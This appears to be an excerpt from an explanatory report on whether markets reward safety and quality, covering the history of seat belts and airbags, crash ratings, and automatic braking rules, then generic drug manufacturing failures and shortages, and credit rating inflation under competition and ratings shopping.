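In the early 1950s, most safety officials blamed crashes on drivers, and carmakers advertised style and horsepower. Researchers at Cornell University instead studied what injured people during a crash. They found that occupants thrown from the car were more than twice as likely to suffer a significant injury as those who stayed inside. Many motorists believed it was safer to be thrown clear, so they saw little point in wearing a seat belt.

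Ford used the Cornell research in its 1956 models. Every car had stronger door latches and a deep steering wheel that gave way slowly when the driver's chest hit it, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the Department of Transportation. Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand, advertised speed and outsold Ford. Ford dropped the safety theme within months, and many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell".

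The sales figures give little support to that conclusion. Ford's car sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose slightly. Chevrolet had also restyled its cars that year while Ford had hardly changed its own, so nobody can tell how Ford would have done with a different campaign. Orders for the optional safety equipment are better evidence. About 45% of buyers ordered the padding and between 11% and 14% ordered belts, compared with 4% who had ordered power steering in its first year, and Ford ran short of belt buckles. Many buyers would therefore pay for some safety equipment, though most would not pay for belts.

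Ronan also repeats the lawyer Ralph Nader's allegation that GM executives pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of crashes put people off driving. If Nader was right, GM was trying to prevent competition on safety, which it feared would shrink the market for all carmakers.

Buyers who wanted seat belts could not tell good ones from bad. Consumers Union, a product-testing organization, bought 39 brands in 1956 and found that two-thirds failed minimum performance tests. The failures included belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. The carmakers' trade association, which GM dominated, had opposed a project to write a common standard.

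In 1959, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, which holds both the chest and the hips and was designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent, giving up exclusive use of the design, but it gained a reputation for safety that has helped it sell cars ever since.

In 1965 Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in crashes and had chosen not to. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologize before a Senate committee. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now sets those standards.

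### The fight over airbags

The government soon required carmakers to install seat belts, but fewer than 20% of occupants wore them (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981, *Auto Safety Regulation*). Regulators therefore wanted passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, and in 1969 they first proposed a rule that would have required airbags. Carmakers objected to the cost and doubted that airbags would work reliably.

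After Ford's leaders lobbied President Nixon in 1971, the government delayed the rule and allowed the seat-belt interlock as an alternative for 1974 models. An interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring it. GM sold about 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976, then stopped, citing weak demand. GM officials later admitted that the company had done too little to promote the airbags.

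The Carter administration issued a new passive-restraint rule in 1977, and the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981. NHTSA reasoned that carmakers would comply by installing cheap automatic belts, which owners could detach. The insurer State Farm challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that it was arbitrary. If detachable belts were the problem, the Court said, the agency should have considered requiring airbags.

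In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, ordered passive restraints in all cars by the 1990 model year, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005). The rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws that met federal criteria. Albaum is not a neutral source, because he had worked for a car insurer that supported airbag rules and had sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research body.

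Carmakers set up a group to lobby for such laws. Airbag supporters also lobbied for belt laws, but for versions that would not meet the federal criteria. New Jersey, for example, capped its fine at $20, below the $25 minimum in the criteria. Many states passed belt laws, but too few qualified, so the rule took effect. In NHTSA's survey of 19 cities, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987.

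Ford tested demand by offering a driver's airbag for about $815 on two family cars. IIHS expected Ford to sell about 17,500 cars with the airbag in 1986. By May 1987 Ford had sold 1,453, and it temporarily cut the airbag's price to $295. In a government survey in early 1986, more than 90% of people had heard of airbags, but only a third said they would pay as much for one as for a car stereo, roughly what an airbag was estimated to cost.

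Two years later Chrysler became the first large American carmaker to commit to airbags as standard equipment. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had bitterly opposed them as president of Ford. In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags collided head-on in Virginia at a closing speed of 70 miles an hour, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*. Both drivers walked away, although one had not been wearing a seat belt. Chrysler built a television campaign around the crash.

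Driver's airbags were in 27% of new cars in the 1990 model year and in 91% of car models by 1994. In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in all new cars and light trucks by the late 1990s, but carmakers moved faster than they had to.

### Did buyers or the rule bring in airbags?

*Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) concluded that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. Mannering and Winston thought this cast doubt on the value of safety regulation.

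Good evidence suggests that buyers came to value airbags. Dole's rule allowed automatic belts, which were cheaper, yet carmakers switched to airbags. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) cites surveys in which the share of consumers who said they would pay $500 for an airbag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992. Airbags also spread through much of northern Europe without any rule requiring them, as did side airbags in the United States after Volvo introduced them in its 1995 models.

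But few people wanted to buy airbags before the rule took effect. Albaum argues that regulation sustained the technology until buyers had evidence that it worked. The airbag industry might have collapsed after 1981 without federal contracts from NHTSA, and Europeans began to want airbags only after hearing about the American experience. Rohlfs and colleagues report that Chrysler said regulation was its main reason for making airbags standard.

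The rule also reduced the extra cost of choosing airbags. Without the rule, a carmaker could install only ordinary belts, but now any car without an airbag needed something like Ford's motorized belts, which added $150 to the car's cost. If an airbag cost a carmaker $400, for example, the rule cut the extra cost of choosing it to $250. Buyers also strongly preferred airbags to automatic belts.

Price alone does not explain why Ford's airbags sold so badly in 1987. Rohlfs and colleagues estimate that a driver's airbag prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles, or one death per 5,000 vehicles over ten years. Ford charged $815, about $1,560 in 2010 dollars. Ignoring injuries and the delay in the benefit, a buyer who paid that much to avoid a 1-in-5,000 chance of death valued a life at $1,560 × 5,000 = $7.8 million. Rohlfs and colleagues estimate from later used-car prices that the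 median buyer valued a life at between $7 million and $13 million. So the airbag may have been worth its price to many people who did not buy it. They may have passed it up because they had not yet seen it work, or because Ford's dealers, who had to order these cars specially, did little to sell them.

The order of events supports Albaum's account, but it can't show that airbags would have disappeared without a rule. Mercedes-Benz was already selling out of cars with optional airbags in 1984. Luxury carmakers might have kept the technology going until it became cheap enough for other cars, though that would probably have taken longer.

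### Airbags that killed children

Some early airbags killed people in crashes they should have survived. The government's test required passive restraints to protect an unbelted adult in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, so carmakers made airbags that inflated with great force. Hard braking could throw an unbelted child up against the airbag just before it inflated. Airbags also endangered babies in rear-facing seats, which put their heads close to the airbag, and short women who sat near the steering wheel.

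Carmakers knew that passenger airbags could endanger children. Ford listed the danger among the unsolved problems in 1986, when it asked for more time to develop the airbags. It got an extension, but engineers had still not solved the problem when the extension ended. By then carmakers were also competing to offer airbags for both the driver and the front passenger. GM was at a disadvantage in the 1994 model year because 44% of its car lines lacked dual airbags, compared with 25% at Ford and Chrysler. A company that held back passenger airbags would have lost customers to companies that offered them, even though the airbags endangered some of those customers' children.

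Albaum reports that until 1997, passenger airbags killed more children under 13 than they saved. These deaths fell after carmakers introduced less forceful airbags in 1998 models and parents moved children to the back seat. NHTSA estimated that by January 2004 airbags had saved almost 14,000 people, far more than they had killed.

News of the deaths may have affected what buyers would pay for airbags. Rohlfs and colleagues estimate that a driver's airbag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to a car's price in 1991 (with wide margins of error). The premium shrank each year and was negative by the early 2000s, perhaps because some buyers thought airbags increased their risk.

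Buyers may also have used some of the added safety to drive faster. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but that these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. But NHTSA estimated that airbags alone cut drivers' deaths by 14%.

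The studies may disagree partly because their methods differ. An early IIHS study compared deaths in frontal crashes, where airbags help most, with deaths in other crashes. If people with airbags drove faster, both kinds of death would rise and the comparison would not show the increase. Winston and colleagues, however, may have had too few crashes in their data to detect a 14% fall in deaths.

### How crash ratings changed car design

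A buyer can see that a car has an airbag but cannot judge the strength of its frame. Crash ratings give buyers some of this information. NHTSA began publishing crash-test results for new cars in 1979 and later turned them into ratings of up to five stars, which measure safety beyond the legal minimum. IIHS runs its own tests, which are often harder.

In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. It imitates a crash into a tree or pole, which misses the main structure at the front of most cars. No law required carmakers to respond, but over the next four years 13 of them changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating of good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

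The new designs seem to have protected people. *IIHS Small Overlap Front Crash Test Makes Impact*, an article on Cars.com, describes a later IIHS study in which drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The researchers controlled for the type and weight of the car and the driver's characteristics, but cars that do well on this test may also be safer in other ways.

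Passengers could not count on the same protection as drivers. In 2016 IIHS crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had a good rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side too. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4 would have rated poor because its structure crumpled up to 13 inches farther into the passenger's side than into the driver's. With the bumper covers off, engineers could see that Toyota had strengthened the two sides differently.

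Results from an older test support the view that carmakers had designed for the small overlap test. IIHS had long run a moderate overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width, and the RAV4 protected its passenger well in that test. Countries that drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on the other side of the car, so a carmaker that sells worldwide has to strengthen both sides. But only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and only on the driver's side.

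Strengthening the driver's side first was not necessarily cynical. Every car on the road has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty, and IIHS had encouraged this approach if it let carmakers improve more vehicles quickly. Toyota said it had not wanted to wait until it could re-engineer both sides, according to Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*. IIHS then began testing the passenger's side and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*, on Cars.com, called the first results promising.

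### What buyers do not pay for

Crash ratings help buyers protect themselves and their families, but a car's design also endangers pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase. Many Americans have bought larger vehicles with tall, blunt fronts, which tend to hit a pedestrian in the chest or head instead of the legs. American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,300 in 2010 to about 7,500 in 2022, although vehicle design is only one of several likely causes. Since 2005, European rules have required carmakers to limit the harm a car's front does to pedestrians. NHTSA did not propose a similar standard until 2024.

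Buyers also cannot pay to avoid a defect they have never heard of. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car Ford developed quickly in the late 1960s to compete with imports. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could tear it open and start a fire. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* claimed that at least 500 people had burned to death in Pintos, and that Ford had not fixed the tank because doing so would cost more than the victims' lives were worth.

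The magazine relied on a Ford document that compared the $137.5 million cost of adding an $11 part to 12.5 million vehicles with $49.5 million in benefits, including 180 deaths avoided, valued at $200,000 each. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected several parts of the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The document concerned fires after rollovers in all American cars and light trucks, not rear-end crashes in Pintos. Ford had prepared it for NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule, and the $200,000 figure came from NHTSA. The agency had linked 27 deaths to fires after rear-end crashes in Pintos, and the car's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars of the time.

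These corrections do not clear Ford. A California appeals court held in 1981 that a jury had enough evidence to conclude that Ford's managers knew of cheap ways to protect the tank and delayed them to save money. Ford had recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978, after the publicity and under pressure from NHTSA.

GM left a defect uncorrected for more than a decade. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a bump could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. An engineer approved the switch in 2002 although it did not meet GM's specification. In 2005 GM rejected several fixes on business grounds, including one that would have added about a dollar to the price of the part. It began recalling 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

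GM's official inquiry found no employee who had knowingly traded safety for cost. For years, engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience because they did not realize that it also turned off the airbags. But GM later admitted that it had failed to tell regulators about the defect once it knew, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. Buyers had little chance to penalize GM in the meantime, because a car with a faulty switch could still earn good crash ratings if the switch stayed on during the test.

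### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when its sensors detect an obstacle and the driver does not react. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and IIHS to put it on at least 95% of their new vehicles, the lighter ones by 2023 and those of up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 kept the promise. Because nearly every large carmaker had signed, none had to fear that rivals would undercut it by leaving the system out.

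The pledge set a low bar, since a system qualified if it could slow the car by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both. Many current systems do much better, which IIHS partly credits to its harder ratings. In 2019 it began rating how well cars avoid pedestrians, and most systems can now detect them. So ratings can lead carmakers to protect people outside the car as well, perhaps because buyers look at the overall award and no driver wants to hit someone.

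In 2024 NHTSA issued a much stricter rule. By September 2029, nearly all new cars and light trucks would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The agency estimated the rule would save 362 lives a year, according to Carscoops, a car news site. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider and then sued in January 2025. It said it supported automatic braking but called the rule "practically impossible with available technology", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025).

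The carmakers also won a delay to changes in the government's ratings. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking and other features to its five-star program from the 2026 model year. It postponed the change by a year after the Alliance complained that the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

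On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the braking deadline for major carmakers to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* justified the delay by citing early tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These results partly support the industry's objection, but they show only what carmakers had achieved four years before the original deadline. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The proposal is open for public comment for 60 days, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA makes the change final.

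## When buyers cannot see quality: generic drugs

Car buyers can look up a crash rating before buying, but buyers of generic drugs have no similar rating. A generic is a copy of a brand-name drug that other companies may sell once patents no longer protect the original. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a generic if it has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original and reaches the bloodstream in about the same way. Pharmacies and hospitals therefore treat approved versions as interchangeable and mostly buy the cheapest.

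Generic versions of the same drug may come from very different factories. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) contrasts a firm with well-trained staff and good raw materials with one that makes an equivalent drug using poorly trained workers and faulty equipment. Patients and pharmacists cannot tell the two products apart. If a patient gets worse, the illness may be the reason, so a bad batch can go unnoticed.

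### How far prices fall

The FDA study *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter, 2019) measured how prices change as more companies enter a market. It covered 181 products that first faced generic competition between 2015 and 2017. The table shows the median generic price if the brand had cost $100 just before the first generic arrived.

| Generic makers | Median generic price |
|---|---|
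| 1 | $61 |
| 2 | $47 |
| 3 | $32 |
| 4 | $21 |
| 6 | $6 |
| 10 or more | $1 |

The first price reductions mostly reduce the profit that the patent protected, and need not affect manufacturing. Manufacturing savings matter more once the price is close to the cost of production. The figures cover only drugs sold through retail pharmacies. Large markets also attract more makers, so the number of competitors may not explain the whole fall in price. *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), by ASPE, a research office in the federal health department, used Medicare data and found smaller reductions of 70% to 80% in markets with ten or more makers.

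However, many generics have few makers. FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), the report of a federal task force, cites research that found that 40% of generic markets had only one manufacturer and the median market had two. OHE, a British health economics research group, concludes from such concentration that buying methods such as tenders, rather than competition between manufacturers, push prices down.

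But a tender can put a company under heavy competitive pressure even if it has only one rival. American hospitals buy through group purchasing organizations, which negotiate for many hospitals. Drug makers told the task force that some contracts let these organizations leave as soon as another supplier offers a lower price. A manufacturer can then lose a large share of its sales over a small difference in price.

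### Why reliable factories earn no more

In 2011 a record 251 drugs went into shortage in the United States, and 73% of them were sterile injectables, which hospitals use for cancer treatment, anesthesia and emergencies. *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (Woodcock and Wosinska, 2013), written by two FDA officials, traced the shortages to the market's failure to "observe and reward quality". Buyers see no difference between versions of a drug, so a company that spends more on its factory cannot charge more. In the earlier condition *w* + *s*·*h* ≥ *c*, the extra price *w* is close to zero.

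Companies therefore spend little on quality until something goes wrong, usually contamination with microbes or particles, and they have to stop a production line. Only a few lines make any given injectable drug, so other manufacturers cannot make up the lost supply.

The shortage then gives the FDA a reason to be lenient if closing a factory would leave patients without an essential drug. Woodcock and Wosinska warn that manufacturers who expect leniency have more reason to take chances with quality.

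Drug Channels' *The FDA Updates Its View of Drug Shortages* (2013), a commentary on the business of selling drugs, said the claim that buyers overlook quality was powerful but unsupported. It questioned whether buyers could still believe the supply was reliable after years of shortages. It also noted that the FDA had an interest in blaming buyers, because a congressional committee had recently blamed the agency's inspections. But a hospital that knows shortages are common still can't tell which supplier will fail next.

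The FDA task force later examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and found that 62% of the shortages followed manufacturing or quality problems. The drugs were also at the 36th percentile of prices for medicines of the same form. This fits the theory, although low prices can also cause shortages by making companies reluctant to produce a drug.

Buyers generally could not find out which factory had made a product. Inspection results were also of little use to them, because passing shows only that a factory meets the legal minimum, which 90% to 95% of manufacturers typically do, according to FDA (2023) training slides. Contracts imposed only weak penalties for failing to deliver.

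A drug maker loses revenue when a production line halts, as the owner of a nuclear reactor does during a shutdown. But the drug maker has less incentive to prevent a halt, because a cheap generic earns little profit per dose. The task force thought that a manufacturer that spent little on its factory might lose only some revenue and reputation, and only temporarily.

### What investigators found in four cases

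Ranbaxy, an Indian company, was one of the largest suppliers of generics to the United States. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). Three of the charges concerned substandard drugs from two Indian factories, and four concerned false statements to the FDA. Ranbaxy had reported testing samples several months apart to see how well its drugs kept, but it had run some of the tests within days of one another. It also kept selling an acne drug for 13 months after the drug failed such a test, according to *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*.

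The government's civil case against Ranbaxy covered sales from April 2003, but the FDA did not ban about 30 of the company's drugs until 2008. In Shapiro's model, a firm that can cheat for five years before anyone stops it will stay honest only if it earns a large premium, and generics do not earn one.

The heparin case of 2008 involved deliberate adulteration. Heparin, a blood thinner, comes from pig intestines, and most of the raw material comes from China. After American dialysis patients had severe allergic reactions, investigators found a synthetic substance in heparin sold by Baxter, a large American company. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012) reports that the substance cost almost 100 times less to produce than heparin and that standard tests could not detect it. Several patients died, although *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by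 Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that the FDA could not establish whether contaminated heparin had caused any particular death.

The FDA believed the motive was money but never found the source of the contamination. Disease had killed many Chinese pigs, and the cost of heparin had more than doubled in six months, which made a cheap substitute more profitable. Falling drug prices therefore do not explain the fraud. Supervision was also very weak. Baxter used the Chinese plant that supplied its active ingredient for about three years before auditing it, and the FDA approved the plant without visiting it, partly because the agency had confused it with another site.

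Cost-cutting played a clearer part in the contamination of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. In 2018 companies in many countries recalled it because the active ingredient from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer, contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. In a warning letter, the FDA said Huahai had changed its chemical process to increase output and lower costs without properly assessing what harmful by-products the new process might create. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the affected batches every day for four years, there would be one additional case of cancer among them. Ignorance also contributed, because routine tests did not check for NDMA and, according to the FDA, neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how it could form.

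In late 2022 FDA inspectors visited an Indian plant belonging to Intas, which made about half of America's cisplatin, a basic chemotherapy drug. They found bags of torn-up quality records and learned that an employee had poured acid on some of them. Intas stopped production, and by early 2023 the United States was short of cisplatin. In a survey that spring, 70% of cancer centers reported a shortage. The FDA later restricted imports from the plant but exempted some scarce drugs, the kind of leniency that Woodcock and Wosinska had described a decade earlier.

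### Indian and American versions of the same drugs

Four scandals cannot show how common bad manufacturing is. In Joon Noh and four colleagues, including Ball, tried to measure it in a 2025 study in *Production and Operations Management*. The FDA treats a drug's place of manufacture as a trade secret, so they used a public database of drug labels to work out which factory made each drug. They matched 2,443 drugs from the United States and emerging economies, overwhelmingly India, by active ingredient, form and how patients take them.

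After adjustment for sales volume and other factors, the Indian versions had 54% more reports of serious harm, such as hospitalization, disability or death. Older drugs accounted for the result, according to a summary from the Kelley School of Business, where Ball teaches. Co-author John Gray suggested that competition to hold down costs intensifies as a drug ages and may reduce its quality.

The Indian manufacturers' trade group rejected the study, arguing that the FDA's database collects reports of suspected harm without proving that the drug was responsible, according to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics* (2025). One event may appear several times, and the reports may reflect the active ingredient more than the factory. Dinesh Thakur, who had exposed the fraud at Ranbaxy, replied that the FDA trusts the same reports enough to base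 recalls on them.

The matched drugs contain the same active ingredient, so the ingredient can't explain the difference. Prejudice is also an unlikely explanation because patients often don't know which country their pills come from, though it may matter when they compare generics with brand-name drugs. MDedge's *Similar Adverse Effects Reported Generic vs Brand AEDs* describes researchers who studied epilepsy drugs and attributed most differences in reported side effects to people's distrust of generics.

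Ball argues that random errors in the database would hide a difference between countries rather than create one, but the errors may not be random. Manufacturers file many of the reports, so a company that passes on every complaint will look worse than one that ignores them. The 54% is good reason to suspect a difference in quality, but it does not measure the rate of injury.

Price pressure alone cannot explain the gap either, because the Indian and American versions compete in the same market. If low prices give every manufacturer a reason to cut corners, something else must make Indian factories more likely to do it.

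### Is weak inspection the real cause?

The FDA has usually inspected American factories with little or no warning but given factories in India and China weeks or months of notice, partly because its inspectors need visas. A manager with that much time can clean the plant and rewrite records.

Ball and his co-authors used a pilot program of surprise inspections in India to test whether advance notice affects the results. Their working paper, which Ball described to the Senate, compared the surprise inspections with earlier, announced ones at the same plants. The odds of receiving the FDA's worst rating were nearly 250% higher without notice. For example, if 11% of announced inspections ended in that rating, about 30% of surprise inspections would.

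The FDA may have chosen plants it had recently begun to suspect, which would exaggerate the effect of surprise. Even so, the result weakens one of the Indian industry's main defenses, the trade group's point that the share of inspections of Indian companies ending in the worst rating fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024. If managers usually knew the inspectors were coming, part of that fall may be due to better preparation.

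The pandemic offered another test, because the FDA largely stopped inspecting in March 2020 while manufacturers still had to compete on price. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and colleagues analyzed inspections from 2012 to 2022 and concluded that the pause may have harmed drug quality (as reported in Eglovitch, 2023).

Weak inspection does not explain every quality failure, because American plants subject to surprise inspections have failed too. Ben Venue, a large maker of injectables in Ohio, halted production in 2011 after repeated quality problems and later closed. Low prices and weak inspection together fit the evidence better than either does alone. Low prices give manufacturers a reason to cut corners, and weak inspection makes them less likely to be caught.

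### Why new drugs are different

A company has to convince the FDA that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress introduced this requirement in 1938, after a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture and killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects abroad, Congress also required proof that a new drug works.

Drug companies still race to launch, but none can get ahead by skipping the trials. This supports Askell and colleagues' view that regulation helps keep drug makers from racing to the bottom. However, the trials miss some dangers. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer study showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

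Generics also need approval, but a manufacturer can get it once and then let standards at its factory slip. Approval works best for dangers in a drug's design, but manufacturing needs supervision for as long as the drug is on sale.

The makers of brand-name drugs also lose more when production stops. GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs* reports that only 11 of the 900 generic sterile injectables approved from 2000 to 2011 (about 1%) had a backup factory, compared with almost 20% of brand-name ones. The same agency regulated both groups, so inspection cannot account for the difference. Higher profits probably explain it, although brand-name makers may also have a greater need for a backup because no other company makes their drug.

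### Rating the factories

In 2013, Woodcock proposed scorecards for drug factories, similar to the hygiene scores some cities give restaurants, so that buyers could see quality. The 2019 task force recommended that the FDA rate how well each factory prevents problems, beyond the legal minimum. Companies would choose whether to publish their ratings, and purchasers could demand to see them. A committee of the National Academies went further in 2022 and called for every label to show quality information and the country of manufacture.

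Ball and colleagues tested that idea by asking thousands of consumers and pharmacists to choose between drugs with different labels. When the labels gave only the country, people strongly preferred American drugs to Chinese or Indian ones. When the labels also included star ratings, people preferred a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star American one. Outside the experiment, though, patients usually take whatever version their pharmacy has bought. Ratings would matter most if large purchasers used them, but hospitals with tight budgets might still choose the cheapest product.

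A bipartisan draft bill in the Senate tried to address this in 2024 by having Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pay hospitals extra for signing longer contracts with reliable suppliers. Incentives and quality measures were still lacking in December 2025, when Pharmacy Times' *A Cup of Coffee or Lifesaving Drugs* (2025) listed both gaps among the causes of shortages of injectable drugs.

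The government has moved faster on inspection. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more surprise visits to foreign factories, to give them the same scrutiny as American ones. In April 2026 it began testing one-day inspections to supplement the usual longer ones. Foley & Lardner's *FDA's One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026) reports that inspectors had completed about 46 and found nothing requiring action in most of them. Shorter visits let the same staff reach more factories, but an inspector with one day has less time to discover falsified records.

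## When the customer wants leniency: credit rating agencies and vehicle inspectors

The FDA's inspectors earn the same salary whether a drug factory passes or fails. In some other industries, private firms compete for the business of the people they check. A company chooses and pays the agency that grades its bonds, and a driver chooses the garage that tests the car's emissions. These customers know what they are buying, but many want a lenient check, which harms investors or people who breathe the exhaust.

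### How a credit rating works, and how issuers shop for one

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Ratings run from AAA down to D, for borrowers that have defaulted, and each step, such as from A to A−, is called a notch. Ratings of BBB− or better count as investment grade. Some investors, including many pension funds, are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so a single notch can decide whether they may buy a bond. Insurers must hold more capital, as a cushion against losses, when their bonds have lower ratings.

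Rating agencies used to charge investors for ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the agencies switched to charging issuers, the organizations that sell the bonds, in the early 1970s, about when cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying. In 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or $425,000 on a $1 billion bond. If a rating one notch higher lowered the interest rate on that bond by 0.1 percentage points, the company would save $1 million a year. The company therefore has a reason to ask several agencies for provisional ratings and publish only the best, a practice called ratings shopping.

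Shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency grades a bond independently and is equally likely to be one notch too low, correct or one notch too high, so its grades are right on average. If the issuer asks three agencies and publishes the best grade, that grade is too high whenever at least one agency errs upward. The chance of this is 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27. The published grade is too low only if all three err downward, which has a chance of 1/27. On average, the published grade is 19/27 − 1/27 = 2/3 of a notch too high.

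| Agencies asked | Chance that the published grade is too high | Average inflation, in notches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.86 |

An investor who knew how many agencies the issuer had asked could adjust for this inflation, but capital rules use the published grade without adjustment. Inflation also grows with the size of the agencies' errors, and would double if they erred by two notches instead of one. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) describes a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which shopping is worst for complex securities, because agencies disagree about them most.

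An agency can also inflate its ratings on purpose to win business. The main deterrent is the risk to its reputation, since investors would ignore an agency whose AAA bonds kept defaulting. But corporate bonds often take 10 or 20 years to mature, so investors learn slowly whether a rating was right. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a firm in this situation stays honest only if it expects large future profits, and a new competitor reduces those profits.

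### What happened when Fitch grew

Moody's and S&P long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. A third agency, Fitch, then expanded through mergers. In the median industry, its share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. That share rose faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more in those industries.

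They found that ratings from the two older agencies rose as Fitch's share grew. Where Fitch's share was higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation), about one company in five had a rating one notch higher, or one in nine when they compared each company with itself over time. The ratings also matched bond yields less closely. Yields are the returns investors demand, which are higher for bonds they think are risky.

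The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Shopping cannot easily explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly sold American corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think that competition from Fitch left the older agencies with less future profit to protect, as Klein and Leffler's theory would predict.

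Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unmeasured industry characteristics. For example, an industry's improving prospects might have both raised its ratings and attracted Fitch. Becker and Milbourn had adjusted for lasting differences between industries and found no sign that Fitch grew faster where profits or borrowing were rising, but those checks could miss other changes within an industry.

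The two teams also studied different companies. According to Vu and colleagues, the effect disappeared after Bae and colleagues both controlled for the unobserved industry effects and left out regulated firms. Becker and Milbourn found a somewhat larger effect on bond ratings when they left out financial companies, but they kept utilities, another regulated industry in which Fitch was strong.

It is therefore doubtful that Fitch's growth raised corporate ratings. Improving industries do not as easily explain why ratings became worse at predicting default. Becker and Milbourn checked whether companies had become harder to judge where Fitch was strong, and found that company accounts predicted default just as well there as elsewhere.

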